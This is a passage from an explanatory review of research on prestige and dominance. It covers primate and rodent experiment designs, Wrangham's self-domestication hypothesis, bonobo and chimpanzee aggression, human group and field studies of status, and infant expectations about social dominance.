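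The evidence so far suggests that a preference for useful partners predates humans, as Chapais's theory requires. There is no good evidence that animals treat a companion's popularity as a sign of skill, or that their regard for a skilled companion extends to matters unrelated to the skill. These may be the parts of prestige that are new in humans. If so, the dispute is partly about whether the older preference should be called "prestige".

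### What experiment could decide the matter?

An experiment could test whether monkeys value skill apart from the food it brings. Each group would have two providers, both low-ranking, similar in age and unrelated to most of the others. One, the expert, would open a puzzle box that every groupmate had tried and failed to open. The other would do nothing, but the same amount of food would drop beside it just as often. The monkeys should groom the two equally if they groom only in return for food, and groom the expert more if they also value skill.

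The researchers would then remove the food and watch for several weeks. Next, they would introduce a different puzzle that neither animal had seen, and record which of the two the others gathered around and gave way to. Finally, they would add newcomers that had watched the group groom the expert but had never seen it solve anything. Throughout, they would record contests over ordinary food to check whether the expert's rank had changed.

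If the extra grooming ended with the food and was equal for both providers, the monkeys would only be trading grooming for food. If they preferred the expert and turned to it for the new puzzle, they would be recognising competence, which would support Chapais's view. If newcomers also sought out and deferred to the expert, it would be hard to argue that prestige is unique to humans.

Lee and Yamamoto also suggest comparing skills that others can learn by watching with skills that they can't. If animals give something in return for information, they should give more for a skill they can learn. Lee and Yamamoto expect learnable skills to matter more in chimpanzees, which use tools more in the wild, and skills that feed the whole group to matter more in bonobos, which share food more readily.

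The experiment would need many groups, because monkeys in the same group influence one another. Blersch and colleagues studied one group, Fruteau and colleagues two, and O'Hearn and colleagues three. A negative result in one species would also not rule out prestige in another.

### What would a laboratory model of prestige need?

A laboratory model of prestige would need animals that can recognise one another, benefit from a companion's skill and give something measurable in return. A mouse might press a lever to feed a skilled companion, or give up some of its own food to sit beside it. The skilled animal should rank below the others in dominance, and a barrier could stop it from biting them.

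The model would also need comparisons with a feared cage-mate, to separate respect from dominance, and with a companion the animal merely associates with food, to separate respect for skill from expectation of a reward. Researchers could then silence the pathway from the mediodorsal thalamus to the prefrontal cortex and see which kinds of deference changed. If the animals stopped giving way to the feared cage-mate but still gave up food for the expert, the two kinds of deference would depend on at least partly different circuits.

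Mice are the most convenient choice because researchers already know how to control these circuits, but there is no evidence yet that mice defer to skill. Macaques, however, have groomed a skilled subordinate, and researchers have begun to block single pathways in their brains.

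## Did a fall in reactive aggression make prestige possible?

One possible reason why prestige became so important in humans is that our ancestors became less hot-tempered. The argument has four steps.

1. In a group ruled by its best fighter, a skilled hunter who can't fight may lose much of the catch to someone who can.
2. Learners need to spend a long time close to an expert. This is dangerous if the expert lashes out at anyone nearby, or if a bully chases learners away.
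3. If people became slower to attack, learners could stay close and experts would have more reason to use their skills.
4. Followers could then reward skill, and a weak but skilful person could gain status.

Experiments on captive chimpanzees support part of this. According to *The founder sociality hypothesis*, dominant chimpanzees often try to take all the food a pair has worked for, which makes their partners less willing to cooperate. More tolerant pairs cooperate almost as well as bonobos. But these experiments tested cooperation over food, not learning from an expert.

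### Are hot-tempered and planned aggression separate in the brain?

Reactive aggression is a hot-tempered response to a threat or frustration, such as punching someone for spilling your drink. Proactive aggression is planned, as when someone waits in ambush for a rival. In *Two types of aggression in human evolution*, the anthropologist Richard Wrangham argues that humans combine a strong tendency towards proactive aggression, as in chimpanzees, with a weak tendency towards reactive aggression, more like bonobos.

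Natural selection could produce this combination only if reactive and proactive aggression were at least partly separate. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2019), Wrangham says they involve the same parts of the brain but different wiring between them. He adds that breeders can produce rats with more proactive and less reactive aggression.

Much of the evidence comes from the hypothalamus. In *The Role of the Lateral Hypothalamus in Violent Intraspecific Aggression*, Haller (2018) explains that its lower middle part controls fights between members of a species, while its outer part controls attacks on prey. The separation isn't complete, because the outer part is also very active when rats with abnormally low levels of stress hormones bite other rats on the head, throat and belly without the usual warning signals. Hunting is also an imperfect model for planning to kill a rival.

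*The dark sides of the brain* (Dugré, Hopfer and Winters, 2025) combined 67 brain-imaging studies of people. Reactive and proactive aggression were both associated with activity in the amygdala. Reactive aggression was also associated with activity in the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain area involved in defence, and in part of the insula, which processes bodily sensations. Proactive aggression was associated with activity in the septal area, which is involved in reward. The result for the periaqueductal grey is fragile, since about four unpublished studies that found no effect could overturn it.

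People who score high on reactive aggression also tend to score high on planned aggression, with a correlation of 0.64. Dugré and colleagues note that this may be partly because some questionnaire items measure both. But if the same genes influence both, selection against reactive aggression would also tend to reduce planned aggression, making the human combination of low reactive and high planned aggression harder to evolve.

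### Did groups kill their bullies?

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that hunter-gatherers prevent anyone from dominating them. Men who try to dominate others face ridicule, reprimands and ostracism, and the group may kill those who persist. Boehm called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy", because the majority controls the would-be alpha. Observers have recorded executions among mobile hunter-gatherers on every inhabited continent, and bullies were common victims. The group often chose one of the victim's relatives to ambush him, presumably to avoid a feud.

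If groups did this for long enough, hot-tempered men would have left fewer children, and people would have become calmer. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, estimates that this selection has lasted at least 12,000 generations.

According to other theories, women preferred gentle mates, or people chose cooperative partners for hunting. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, objects that only a coalition could have stopped a violent man from ignoring these preferences. Otherwise, he could have forced women to mate with him and taken food from people who refused to hunt with him, much as a male lion feeds on prey that females have killed.

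Wrangham thinks the crucial change was better language, which let people find out who else wanted a bully dead and agree on how to kill him at little risk to themselves. That would also explain why chimpanzees haven't become less aggressive in the same way, though nobody knows when human language became good enough. Weapons would have made a coalition's task easier, but they can't easily explain why only our own species shows signs of lower aggression, because people had well-made throwing spears at least 400,000 years ago and Neanderthals had dangerous weapons too.

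Chimpanzees sometimes gang up on a member of their own group. Wrangham reviewed Boehm's collection of 13 severe attacks on adult males. Alpha males joined the attack in six cases and were the victims in only three. In one case, the alpha male Pimu bit a rival he was grooming, and the two fought. Four other males then attacked the wounded Pimu, who died. The male that led them became the new alpha. Such attacks either replace one bully with another or strengthen the existing one.

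The execution hypothesis has several weaknesses. Nobody knows how often people killed bullies hundreds of thousands of years ago, or how often they would have needed to do so to change human temperament. Researchers also haven't fully modelled when subordinates would benefit from killing an alpha, who can be useful to the group as a strong leader. And executions might have favoured men who could control their temper when outnumbered over men who were calm by nature.

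Cheng (2020), in *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy*, reports that in many forager societies, successful hunters have no right to decide who gets the meat, and their families get no larger share. Cheng suggests that sharing protects everyone when food supplies are unpredictable. So the first step of the argument needs changing. Controlling bullies may have allowed skilled hunters to gain respect and influence, but it didn't necessarily allow them to keep their catch.

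### Do bones and genes show that humans became tamer?

Wrangham calls a fall in reactive aggression "self-domestication" when no other species caused it. He reports that aggressive conflict within groups is 100 to 1,000 times less frequent in humans today than in wild chimpanzees and bonobos. But this comparison doesn't show when the difference arose, or how much of it is due to temperament and how much to laws and customs.

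Skull injuries haven't settled whether reactive aggression fell. In one comparison, about 5% of skulls had injuries in both early *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals. Hunting accidents may have caused some of the injuries, and the lighter skulls of *Homo sapiens* may have broken more easily.

The main evidence is therefore indirect. Domesticated mammals tend to have smaller bodies, shorter faces with smaller teeth, smaller brains and less difference between the sexes than their wild relatives, a set of traits called the domestication syndrome. The oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old and already have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brow ridges than earlier humans. However, human brains began to shrink only in roughly the last 30,000 years.

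#### What does the BAZ1B study add?

A leading explanation for the domestication syndrome involves neural crest cells, which move through the early embryo and help form the face, the pigment cells and the glands that produce stress hormones. If fewer of these cells form, or they move more slowly, an animal might have a shorter face, white patches and a calmer response to stress.

Zanella, Vitriolo and colleagues (2019), in *Dosage analysis of the 7q11.23 Williams region*, studied BAZ1B, one of the genes that people with Williams syndrome have only one working copy of. People with the syndrome have distinctive faces and are often unusually friendly to strangers. According to Wrangham, the researchers found that BAZ1B regulates many genes involved in the movement and upkeep of neural crest cells. Differences between modern humans and their extinct relatives, the Neanderthals and Denisovans,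 suggest that these cells form and move more slowly in modern humans.

The study is good evidence about how the modern human face evolved, but weaker evidence about temperament. People with Williams syndrome lack one copy of many other genes, which could explain their friendliness. The link between neural crest cells and tameness is also unproven, so slower cells could have changed the human face without making people calmer.

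#### Does tameness change the rest of the body?

The best-known evidence for the domestication syndrome comes from foxes. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred them for tameness alone, and later generations also developed other traits common in domesticated animals. If selection for tameness also produces these traits, a shorter face in a fossil might indicate a calmer temperament.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced Belyaev's foxes to eastern Canada and found that they were not wild when the experiment began. Some of their unusual traits may therefore have been present before Belyaev started selecting for tameness. The team also looked for the syndrome in other domesticated species. Elinor Karlsson, the paper's senior author, told ScienceAlert that "we just couldn't find convincing evidence" that selecting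 for tameness changes other traits predictably.

A reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of the criticism of the fox experiment but argues that Lord and colleagues defined the syndrome too narrowly, leaving out traits that most domesticated animals share. Neither side doubts that Belyaev bred tamer foxes.

The dispute matters more for humans than for foxes, because researchers can test a fox's temperament directly but have to infer an early human's from its bones. Wrangham accepts that the traits in the syndrome vary unpredictably between species, and that human faces, teeth and bodies might have changed for separate reasons. He still thinks self-domestication is the best explanation, because no other known kind of selection produces the whole set. The bones are consistent with his hypothesis, but they aren't strong evidence that people became less aggressive 300,000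 years ago.

### Are bonobos really less aggressive?

Bonobos seemed to be a living example of self-domestication. In 2012, Brian Hare and others proposed that female bonobos had banded together against aggressive males and preferred to mate with gentler ones. Bonobos have shorter faces and smaller teeth and brains than chimpanzees, their closest relatives, and domesticated animals differ from their wild ancestors in the same ways.

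In *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024) compared 12 male bonobos at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo with 14 male chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania. They followed individual males for more than 9,000 hours in total.

| | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time between aggressive acts involving a male | About 4 hours | About 12 hours |
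| Share of these acts that were by males against females | 3% | 32% |
| Share of males' own attacks made with male allies | 1% | 13% |

Aggressive acts were 2.8 times as frequent in the bonobos, or 3.0 times when the researchers counted only acts involving physical contact. In both species, males that were more physically aggressive also mated more. The two male bonobos with the highest rates of physical aggression fathered 80% of the offspring of the bonobo males studied. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that selection works against aggressive male bonobos.

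The difference between chimpanzees and bonobos in how often males fight may depend on the population. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, studied 189 apes in 22 zoo groups and found no clear difference between the species in overall aggression, though groups of the same species varied widely. In a comparison of wild apes, male chimpanzees at Kalinzu in Uganda showed more physical aggression than male bonobos at Wamba in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

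Hare told Zimmer (2024) that parts of the hypothesis "clearly need refinement", but added, "Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't." Nobody has confirmed a killing by a bonobo, so selection may have made their aggression less severe without making it rarer. That would only weakly support the argument about prestige, because frequent minor attacks could still keep learners away. Neither Mouginot's team nor Bryon's separated reactive from proactive aggression, but a male bonobo that often attacks other males is a poor example of low reactive aggression.

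Mouginot and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may fight less often than bonobos because a chimpanzee's opponent can call on allies, which makes fights more dangerous. The hawk–dove game also predicts that fights become rarer as they become more dangerous. In the earlier example, doubling the harm from losing a fight would cut the stable share of hawks from 20% to 10%. Chimpanzees could therefore fight less often without being calmer by nature, and the same might be true of humans with armed neighbours.

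### Which came first, tolerance or prestige?

Low aggression might have been a precondition for prestige, a consequence of it, or a companion that developed for some of the same reasons.

A learner needs some tolerance from an expert, but this doesn't require the whole species to become calmer. In Stammbach's experiment, high-ranking macaques came to tolerate a subordinate that could work the food machine, even though they belonged to one of the less tolerant macaque species. Even fairly aggressive animals can therefore make an exception for a useful companion.

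Tolerance alone is not enough to produce prestige either. Male tamarins, small South American monkeys, share mates with little sign of a dominance hierarchy, and some macaque species are much more tolerant than others, but there is no good evidence of prestige in any of these monkeys. They may have too little to learn from experts for deference to be worthwhile, as Henrich and Gil-White's theory would predict.

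Prestige could also have reduced aggression. If skill brought people allies and mates, they would have had less to gain from fighting. Wrangham's objection to other theories applies here too, since a bully could have taken those benefits by force. But a skilled hunter who expects a bully to take the meat can stop hunting, and a bully can't easily force someone to teach well. Prestige might have weakened bullies somewhat even before groups could safely kill them.

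The third possibility is that better language encouraged both changes. It would have helped people plan against a bully, explain a technique, and tell others who was good at it. Low aggression and prestige could then have developed together and reinforced each other.

Each possibility makes different predictions.

| Low aggression was... | What should appear first | What living animals should show |
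|---|---|---|
| A precondition | Lower aggression, then skills that require expert teachers | More deference to skill in tolerant species |
| A consequence | Expert skills and prestige, then lower aggression | Some deference to skill even in aggressive species |
| A companion | Better language, then both | Little deference to skill without better communication, even in tolerant species |

The available dates don't show whether reactive aggression fell before prestige appeared. The well-made spears from 400,000 years ago are older than the earliest *Homo sapiens* skulls, which suggests that difficult crafts came before the changes in the face. But changes in genes linked to self-domestication may date from 300,000 to 500,000 years ago, so they could have come before or after the spears. People could also have learned to make spears from their parents, without prestige playing any part. Researchers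 could help date the fall in reactive aggression by finding genes that clearly affect it in living people, then using ancient DNA to estimate when the relevant variants spread. Prestige would still be hard to date, because there is no fossil evidence of deference.

Experiments on living animals may be more informative. Researchers could repeat Stammbach's experiment in strict and tolerant macaque species to see whether tolerant monkeys groom a skilled subordinate more. Rats bred for low reactive aggression would allow a cleaner comparison, because they differ less from ordinary rats than one macaque species does from another. Researchers could teach one rat in each group to produce food for the others, then test whether the calmer rats stay closer to it, learn more from it and give it more in return.

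## How are dominance and prestige measured in human groups?

Researchers can only infer what a macaque thinks of a groupmate, but they can ask people whom they fear and whom they respect. They can then check whether feared or respected people have more influence than others. The answers are harder to interpret than they look, partly because the same people often rate both someone's prestige and their influence.

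### What do researchers ask, and what do they count?

The most common questionnaire comes from Joey Cheng, Jessica Tracy and Joseph Henrich, who published it in 2010. Group members rate one another from 1 to 7 on statements like these:

| Prestige | Dominance |
|---|---|
| I respect and admire this person | I'm afraid of this person |
| I seek this person's advice on various matters | This person enjoys having control over others in the group |
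| Others in the group recognise this person's talents | This person will use aggressive tactics to get his or her way |

A single rating mixes several things. Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, separated them with the social relations model, which treats each rating as a sum:

group average + rater's generosity + target's reputation + what is particular to the pair

Suppose Ana gives Ben a 6 for prestige in a group where the average rating is 4. If Ana rates everyone half a point high and the group rates Ben one point above average, the remaining half point is Ana's own regard for Ben. Researchers usually use Ben's reputation in the group, here +1, as his score. This removes the effect of generous raters, but it also hides that Ben may frighten one person and impress another.

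Researchers need to measure influence separately from prestige, or they would be treating a high prestige score as evidence of itself. Group members, or outsiders watching a video, can rate who led the discussion. Researchers can also compare each person's private opinion with the group's final decision, or track whom viewers of the video look at. In a village, they can ask people to pick out photographs of neighbours they respect, fear or help, which produces a network of nominations.

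### What would make them separate dimensions?

The correlation between dominance and prestige was 0.12 among college sports teammates and 0.01 in the groups of strangers that Cheng and colleagues studied. A correlation this close to 0 suggests that the two are separate. If they were opposite ends of one scale, people high in one would be low in the other, and the correlation would be close to −1.

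A low correlation is not enough, because one of the two might have nothing to do with status. Each should also predict influence when researchers hold the other constant. For dominance, this separate effect is

(*r*<sub>DI</sub> − *r*<sub>DP</sub> × *r*<sub>PI</sub>) / (1 − *r*<sub>DP</sub>²)

where *r* is a correlation and D, P and I stand for dominance, prestige and influence. Suppose influence correlates at 0.5 with dominance and 0.7 with prestige. If dominance and prestige are unrelated, the separate effect of dominance is also 0.5. If they correlate at 0.7, it falls to 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02, because prestige could account for nearly everything that dominance seemed to contribute.

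Three theories lead to different predictions about how dominance and prestige affect status. If people grant status only for competence, dominance should have no effect, or a negative one, once prestige is held constant. If status depends on intimidation, prestige should have no effect. If dominance and prestige are separate routes to status, both should have positive effects.

The low correlations between dominance and prestige scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020), in *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, point out that the questionnaire's designers chose items that would keep the two scores separate. An item about being a fierce defender of the group, for example, might have raised both. Leaving such items out makes the two routes to status look more separate than they may be in real life.

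### Do both routes work among strangers?

Cheng and colleagues put 191 Canadian students who had never met into 36 same-sex groups of four to six. Each student first worked alone on a task called Lost on the Moon, ranking 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing. The groups then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, and each member of a high-scoring group would earn $5. Afterwards, the students privately rated one another.

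Students who scored high on either dominance or prestige had more influence, as judged by their groupmates and by outsiders who watched the videos. The group's final ranking was also closer to the ranking these students had made alone. Each kind of status predicted influence independently of the other, as the two-route theory requires.

Popularity can't explain both results, because groupmates liked prestigious students but not dominant ones. Zeng and colleagues add that the dislike was clear only among women, for whom dominance and likeability correlated at −0.24. Among men the correlation was 0.08, not reliably different from zero.

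In a second experiment, new participants watched short clips of the discussions while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They looked more at students high in dominance or prestige than at students low in both.

The comparison with private rankings is the best evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of who was influential. But a student who held the most common opinion beforehand would end up close to the group's decision even without influencing it.

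In earlier experiments, actors who behaved in a domineering way gained little influence. Cheng and colleagues argue that these actors posed no real threat, because participants resisted them or saw them only on video. The researchers therefore measured dominance by how much fear a person caused, intentionally or not. This tests the theory more fairly, but it leaves out people who tried to intimidate the group and failed. The results suggest that feared people gain influence, but they don't show that attempts at bullying usually work.

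### Does the influence of dominant people last?

Twenty minutes may be too short for a group to turn against a bully. *On the dynamics of social hierarchy* (Redhead, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) followed 263 students at a North American university for a 16-week semester. The researchers randomly assigned them to 66 mixed-sex teams of three to five, which worked together for four hours a week on a project worth 30% of the final grade. The students rated their teammates' prestige, dominance and rank in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 16.

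In week 2, both routes predicted rank. With the other held constant, the correlation was 0.32 for prestige and 0.20 for dominance. To see what happened next, the researchers fitted equations for how each rating changes. Apart from random disturbances, the estimates were:

change in rank = −0.66 × rank + 0.33 × prestige + 0.12 × dominance

change in prestige = −1.07 × prestige + 1.10 × rank − 0.20 × dominance

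Here, rank, prestige and dominance each refer to how far a student currently is above or below their usual level. The negative numbers at the start mean that a student who rises or falls tends to drift back toward that level.

A rise in prestige was followed by a rise in rank (0.33, with a 95% credible interval of 0.05 to 0.66). The estimate for dominance was smaller, and its interval (−0.09 to 0.38) included both zero and 0.33, so dominance might have had no effect or mattered as much as prestige. Cheng later wrote that dominant students' influence declined sharply and even ceased, but the estimates are too uncertain to show this. Redhead and colleagues call the long-term result for dominance inconclusive.

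An effect of dominance would also have been hard to detect. Dominance ratings averaged between 2.6 and 2.8 out of 7, so most students didn't find their teammates domineering, and the ratings were noisier than those for prestige.

The effect of rank on prestige is the clearest result (1.10, with an interval of 0.66 to 1.58). Becoming a leader seems to improve a person's reputation for talent more than that reputation helps them become a leader. Researchers who measured rank and prestige only once would find them correlated, and might wrongly conclude that the correlation came entirely from prestige raising rank.

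Another team study, described by Zeng and colleagues, found that dominant members' influence lasted. It followed more than 350 business students who worked intensively in teams of five or six for a month. Those whom teammates rated as dominant at the start had more influence at the end, even after the researchers accounted for their initial influence. Zeng and colleagues think dominance matters more in groups with weaker egalitarian norms, which might explain why the two studies differ.

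### Do groups respect whoever knows the most?

*Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* (Brand and Mesoudi, 2019) studied 30 Cornish groups of five people, including sports clubs, bands and volunteers. The average age was 46. Members answered 40 two-choice questions, such as whether a camel weighs 48 or 480 kilograms, first alone and then as a team competing for £500. They also chose a high scorer to represent their group in a quiz. The average score alone was 28.6, compared with about 20 expected from guessing.

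As among the Canadian students, members whom others rated as influential in the team discussion had higher ratings for both prestige and dominance, and the two ratings were independent. Prestigious people were liked more and dominant people less.

But members who did well in the quiz had no more prestige than those who did badly, even though their teammates had noticed how much they knew. We can tell the teammates noticed because they tended to vote for high scorers without having seen the scores.

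Brand and Mesoudi suggest two explanations for this result that are compatible with the theory that people gain prestige for their knowledge. A rowing club has little reason to respect a member for knowing general facts, such as the weight of a camel, and respect may take longer to change than one quiz allows. A stronger test would compare prestige with rowing skill in a rowing club, or with quiz scores in a pub quiz team.

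Other results fit the theory better. Before the quiz, members had named people in the group they would like to learn from. These people had higher prestige than others but not higher dominance. Captains and administrators were higher in both, perhaps because their position lets them reward and punish people as well as help them.

The two ratings were not always independent. When participants rated influential public figures, those rated high in prestige tended to be rated low in dominance. People may form a simpler impression of a politician they have never met than of a teammate they row with every week.

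### What do field studies find?

People in a small community can't get away from a bully as easily as students in a group project can. In 2008, Chris von Rueden, Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan published a study of status among Tsimane men, who hunt, forage and farm in Bolivia. Zeng and colleagues report that stronger and larger men were more likely to win fights, get their way in disputes and have social support, but that strength did not bring them more respect.

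The two-route theory predicts that pattern, since a strong man seems to get his way without others thinking more highly of him. But strength is only a stand-in for dominance. A strong man may also be a useful ally, so others could be giving him extra support for that reason and not out of fear.

Both kinds of status may affect how many children a man has. Zeng and colleagues reanalysed data from small-scale societies and found that physically formidable men had more surviving children, as did good hunters. Too few studies had measured both traits to show whether strength helps men who are not good hunters.

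#### Who gains from a reputation in rural Colombia?

Redhead and colleagues worked with 496 adults in four rural Colombian communities. Each participant looked at photographs of the community's adults and put tokens on the photographs of those they considered especially worthy of respect. They did the same for those they considered dominant, trusted, feared, liked and so on.

They then played three games with real money, using the same photographs. Participants made their choices in private, and nobody learned who had done what.

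- In the giving game, a player could keep a stack of coins or put any number of them on other people's photographs.
- In the taking game, a coin already lay on every photograph, and the player could take it or leave it for that person.
- In the punishment game, a player could pay 1,000 pesos to cut someone else's earnings by 4,000.

On average, the money at stake for each player was about $45, or two days' pay at the minimum wage.

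The researchers extended the social relations model to all the games and nominations at once. For each kind of choice, the log-odds that person *i* chooses person *j* are

*η* + *α*<sub>*i*</sub> + *β*<sub>*j*</sub> + *δ*<sub>*ij*</sub>

where *η* is how common the choice is, *α*<sub>*i*</sub> is how often *i* chooses anyone, *β*<sub>*j*</sub> is how often others choose *j*, and *δ*<sub>*ij*</sub> is particular to the pair. If *δ* for "respects" goes with *δ* for "gives to", people give more to the individuals they personally respect. If *β* for the two go together, people with a good reputation receive more from the community in general.

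Players gave more to people they respected, took less from them and punished them less. Widely respected people also received more from players who had not named them as worthy of respect.

In three of the four communities, people were somewhat more likely to give to those they saw as dominant and to call them friends. But they also distrusted and feared them more, punished them more and, except in the coastal community, took more from them. Overall, people received less money from others if they had a reputation for dominance and more if they had a reputation for prestige. The punishment result is based on few decisions, because players punished in fewer than 1% of possible cases.

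In three communities, dominant people also tended to give more to those who saw them as dominant. Redhead and colleagues suggest that dominant people give selectively to keep a few allies while much of the community resents them.

These are good measures of support, but they do not show whether prestige makes people richer or happier in daily life. They may also understate what dominance achieves, because people obey a feared person when they expect to suffer for refusing, and secret games remove that threat. A shopkeeper who pays a local strongman every month might well take the strongman's coin in a game where nobody can find out.

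### Does status come only from benefits?

Durkee and colleagues argue that benefits to others explain most of human status. They used a list of 240 traits, acts and events, such as being strong, being nasty to others and doing charity work. In 14 countries, 2,751 people had rated how each would affect a man's or woman's "status and reputation" among peers. Separate groups of Americans rated what each item implied about a person's ability and willingness to help or harm others.

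With the other ratings held constant, items that implied an ability or willingness to help raised status, with effects of 0.28 to 0.60. The ability to harm had a small effect for men (0.11) and no clear effect for women (0.06). Willingness to harm had no clear effect for either. Each of the four ratings was associated with higher status on its own, so harm seemed to matter little only after the researchers accounted for benefits.

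Zeng and colleagues make three main objections.

- The word "reputation" leads people to think of prestige, and some of the translations made this worse. In some languages, the word used for status meant "prestige".
- The ratings of benefit and harm overlapped heavily, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. In real groups, dominance and prestige are usually almost uncorrelated.
- People give way to a dominant person against their own wishes, but surveys that ask about "status" or "influence" may mainly pick up willing deference.

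Critics who reanalysed the data to deal with the overlap found that dominance played a clear role, though still a smaller one than prestige.

The point about wording is strong, because asking how an act affects someone's reputation is a poor way to find out whether others will obey that person. Zeng and colleagues also argue that norms against coercion, like those that restrain bullies among foragers, make dominance subtler in humans and its effect on status more variable. This argument is harder to test, since it could be used to dismiss almost any study in which dominance had little effect. It would be more convincing if researchers measured a group's norms first and then predicted how well dominance would work there.

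A third view is that dominance can bring status, but only when followers expect to gain from it. *Dominance meets competence* (2026) treats dominance as a kind of competence that is useful when a group needs someone to settle internal conflicts, defend resources or deal with outside threats. *Rebels with a cause?* partly fits this view, reporting that people are usually reluctant to give dominant people influence, but prefer them more as leaders or allies during economic uncertainty or competition between groups.

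Cheng and colleagues' example of a dominant leader, Henry Ford II, shows how hard it can be to choose between these views. He ran the Ford Motor Company from 1945 to 1980, humiliated his employees, and reminded those who contradicted him, "My name is on the building." He also gets credit for reviving the company. His managers may have obeyed because he could sack them, because they thought the company needed him, or both.

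Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as status.

| What the researchers measured | Where | Effect of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on a group decision | Cheng and colleagues, Canadian students | Positive |
| Getting one's way in a dispute | Tsimane men | Positive, using strength as a stand-in |
| Respect | Tsimane men | None found |
| Votes to represent the group | Brand and Mesoudi, Cornish clubs | None found |
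| Money received in secret games | Redhead and colleagues, Colombia | Negative |
| Effect on "status and reputation" | Durkee and colleagues, 14 countries | Little or none |

Dominance seems to help people get their way, but it does little to earn deference that others give by choice. If status includes unwilling deference, the evidence favours two routes, but if it means esteem, Durkee and colleagues are closer to the truth. The third view explains well why a frightened group might choose a forceful leader. It explains less well why a man wins a dispute because he is strong, since his opponent may gain nothing except avoiding a fight.

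### How much could rater bias explain?

When the same people judge someone's prestige and influence on the same questionnaire, a good general impression can raise both ratings. In Redhead and colleagues' student teams, average prestige and average rank correlated at 0.78. Some of the items also overlap, since the rank score included whether a teammate was assertive, which is close to dominance, and had high status, which is close to prestige.

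Zeng and colleagues report that groupmates usually agree closely about who is dominant, but their shared impression could still be wrong. For example, someone who talks a lot may seem forceful, knowledgeable and influential to both groupmates and outsiders watching a video of the group.

In the Cornish study, prestige was correlated with the influence that teammates reported, but not with quiz scores or votes, which were measured separately from the ratings. Rated influence did predict the votes, however, so the influence ratings reflected something real.

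Researchers could reduce the bias by taking prestige ratings from half of a group and influence ratings from the other half. They could also extend the Moon task by asking each member to make a new ranking alone after the group had agreed on one, knowing that the others would never see it. Members who had followed someone out of respect should move towards that person's ranking, while those who had only been afraid to argue should return to their earlier views.

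## When do children tell force from respect?

Babies can't say whom they fear or respect, so researchers measure how long they look at a scene or which of two puppets they reach for. The results suggest that by about their first birthday, babies expect the bigger of two characters to win a conflict. By 21 months, they seem to expect people to keep obeying a respected leader, but not necessarily a bully, after that person has left. But these findings come from small groups of children, and a famous result from the same field recently failed to replicate.

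### How can looking reveal what a baby expects?

In a typical experiment, infants watch characters act out a scene several times and then see two different endings. If the infants look longer at one ending, researchers infer that it surprised them, much as an adult might stare at a ball rolling uphill.

This inference can be wrong, because infants may also look longer at a scene with more movement or at a familiar one. *ManyBabies 5*, a plan for a large study of this problem, calls the causes of infants' looking preferences "poorly understood". Researchers therefore add control scenes that keep the movement but remove its social meaning.

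Reaching for a puppet seems easier to interpret, but each infant often makes only one choice. In *Stability of infants' preference for prosocial others*, 13 of 20 infants first chose a helpful puppet over an unhelpful one, but 13 of 20 also chose whichever puppet was on the right. Neither result clearly differed from chance.

In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who pushed it back down. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a 2025 paper Hamlin co-wrote, describes a repeat of the experiment with 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories. Only 49% chose the helper, about what random reaching would produce.

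Other findings have held up better. *Do infants use cues of saliva-sharing to infer close relationships?* (2025) reports that when a puppet was in distress, infants looked longer at a person who had shared saliva with it, as in the original study. Unlike in the original study, they did not tend to look at that person first.

### When do babies expect the bigger one to win?

In *Big and Mighty*, Thomsen and colleagues (2011) showed infants a cartoon of two blocks, one large and one small, each with an eye and a mouth. The blocks first crossed a stage one at a time, in opposite directions. Then they met in the middle and bumped into each other three times. In one ending, the small block bowed and moved aside to let the large one pass, and in the other, the large block gave way.

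Sixteen infants aged 11 to 16 months looked for an average of 20 seconds when the large block gave way to the small one, and 12 seconds when the small one gave way. The researchers then tested 16 infants in each of four age groups that were younger or spanned fewer months.

| Age | Looking time when the large block gave way | Looking time when the small block gave way |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6.0 seconds | 8.2 seconds |
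| 9 months | 11.9 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| 10 months | 21.7 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
| 12–13 months | 29.0 seconds | 18.0 seconds |

Thomsen and colleagues conclude that the expectation develops between 8 and 10 months. The exact age is less certain than that, because they tested each age group for a difference in only one direction. Testing in both directions would leave a clear result only at 12 to 13 months.

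The controls make simpler explanations less likely. Infants showed no clear difference when a block bowed alone on stage, when it bowed behind the other block's back, or when the blocks had no faces and glided past each other. So the size of the bowing block seemed to matter only when the two were in each other's way.

Infants consider allies as well as size when predicting who will win a conflict. *Infants distinguish between leaders and bullies* (Margoni, Baillargeon and Surian, 2018) reviews an experiment in which infants aged 6 to 12 months expected a character from a group of three to prevail over one from a group of two. According to *Infants infer third-party social dominance relationships based on visual access*, infants aged 9 to 12 months expected a character to win when its allies could see the conflict and its opponent's could not. When no allies could see the conflict, the infants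 had no clear expectation, even if one character had more allies.

#### Do they expect the same one to win again?

Size and allies can help an infant predict who will win a first meeting, but a dominance relationship should last from one meeting to the next. Mascaro and Csibra (2012), in *Representation of stable social dominance relations by human infants*, tested whether infants expect this, using characters of similar size. In one experiment, which Margoni and colleagues describe, 12-month-olds saw character A repeatedly take objects that character B also wanted. The infants then looked longer if B took the next one.

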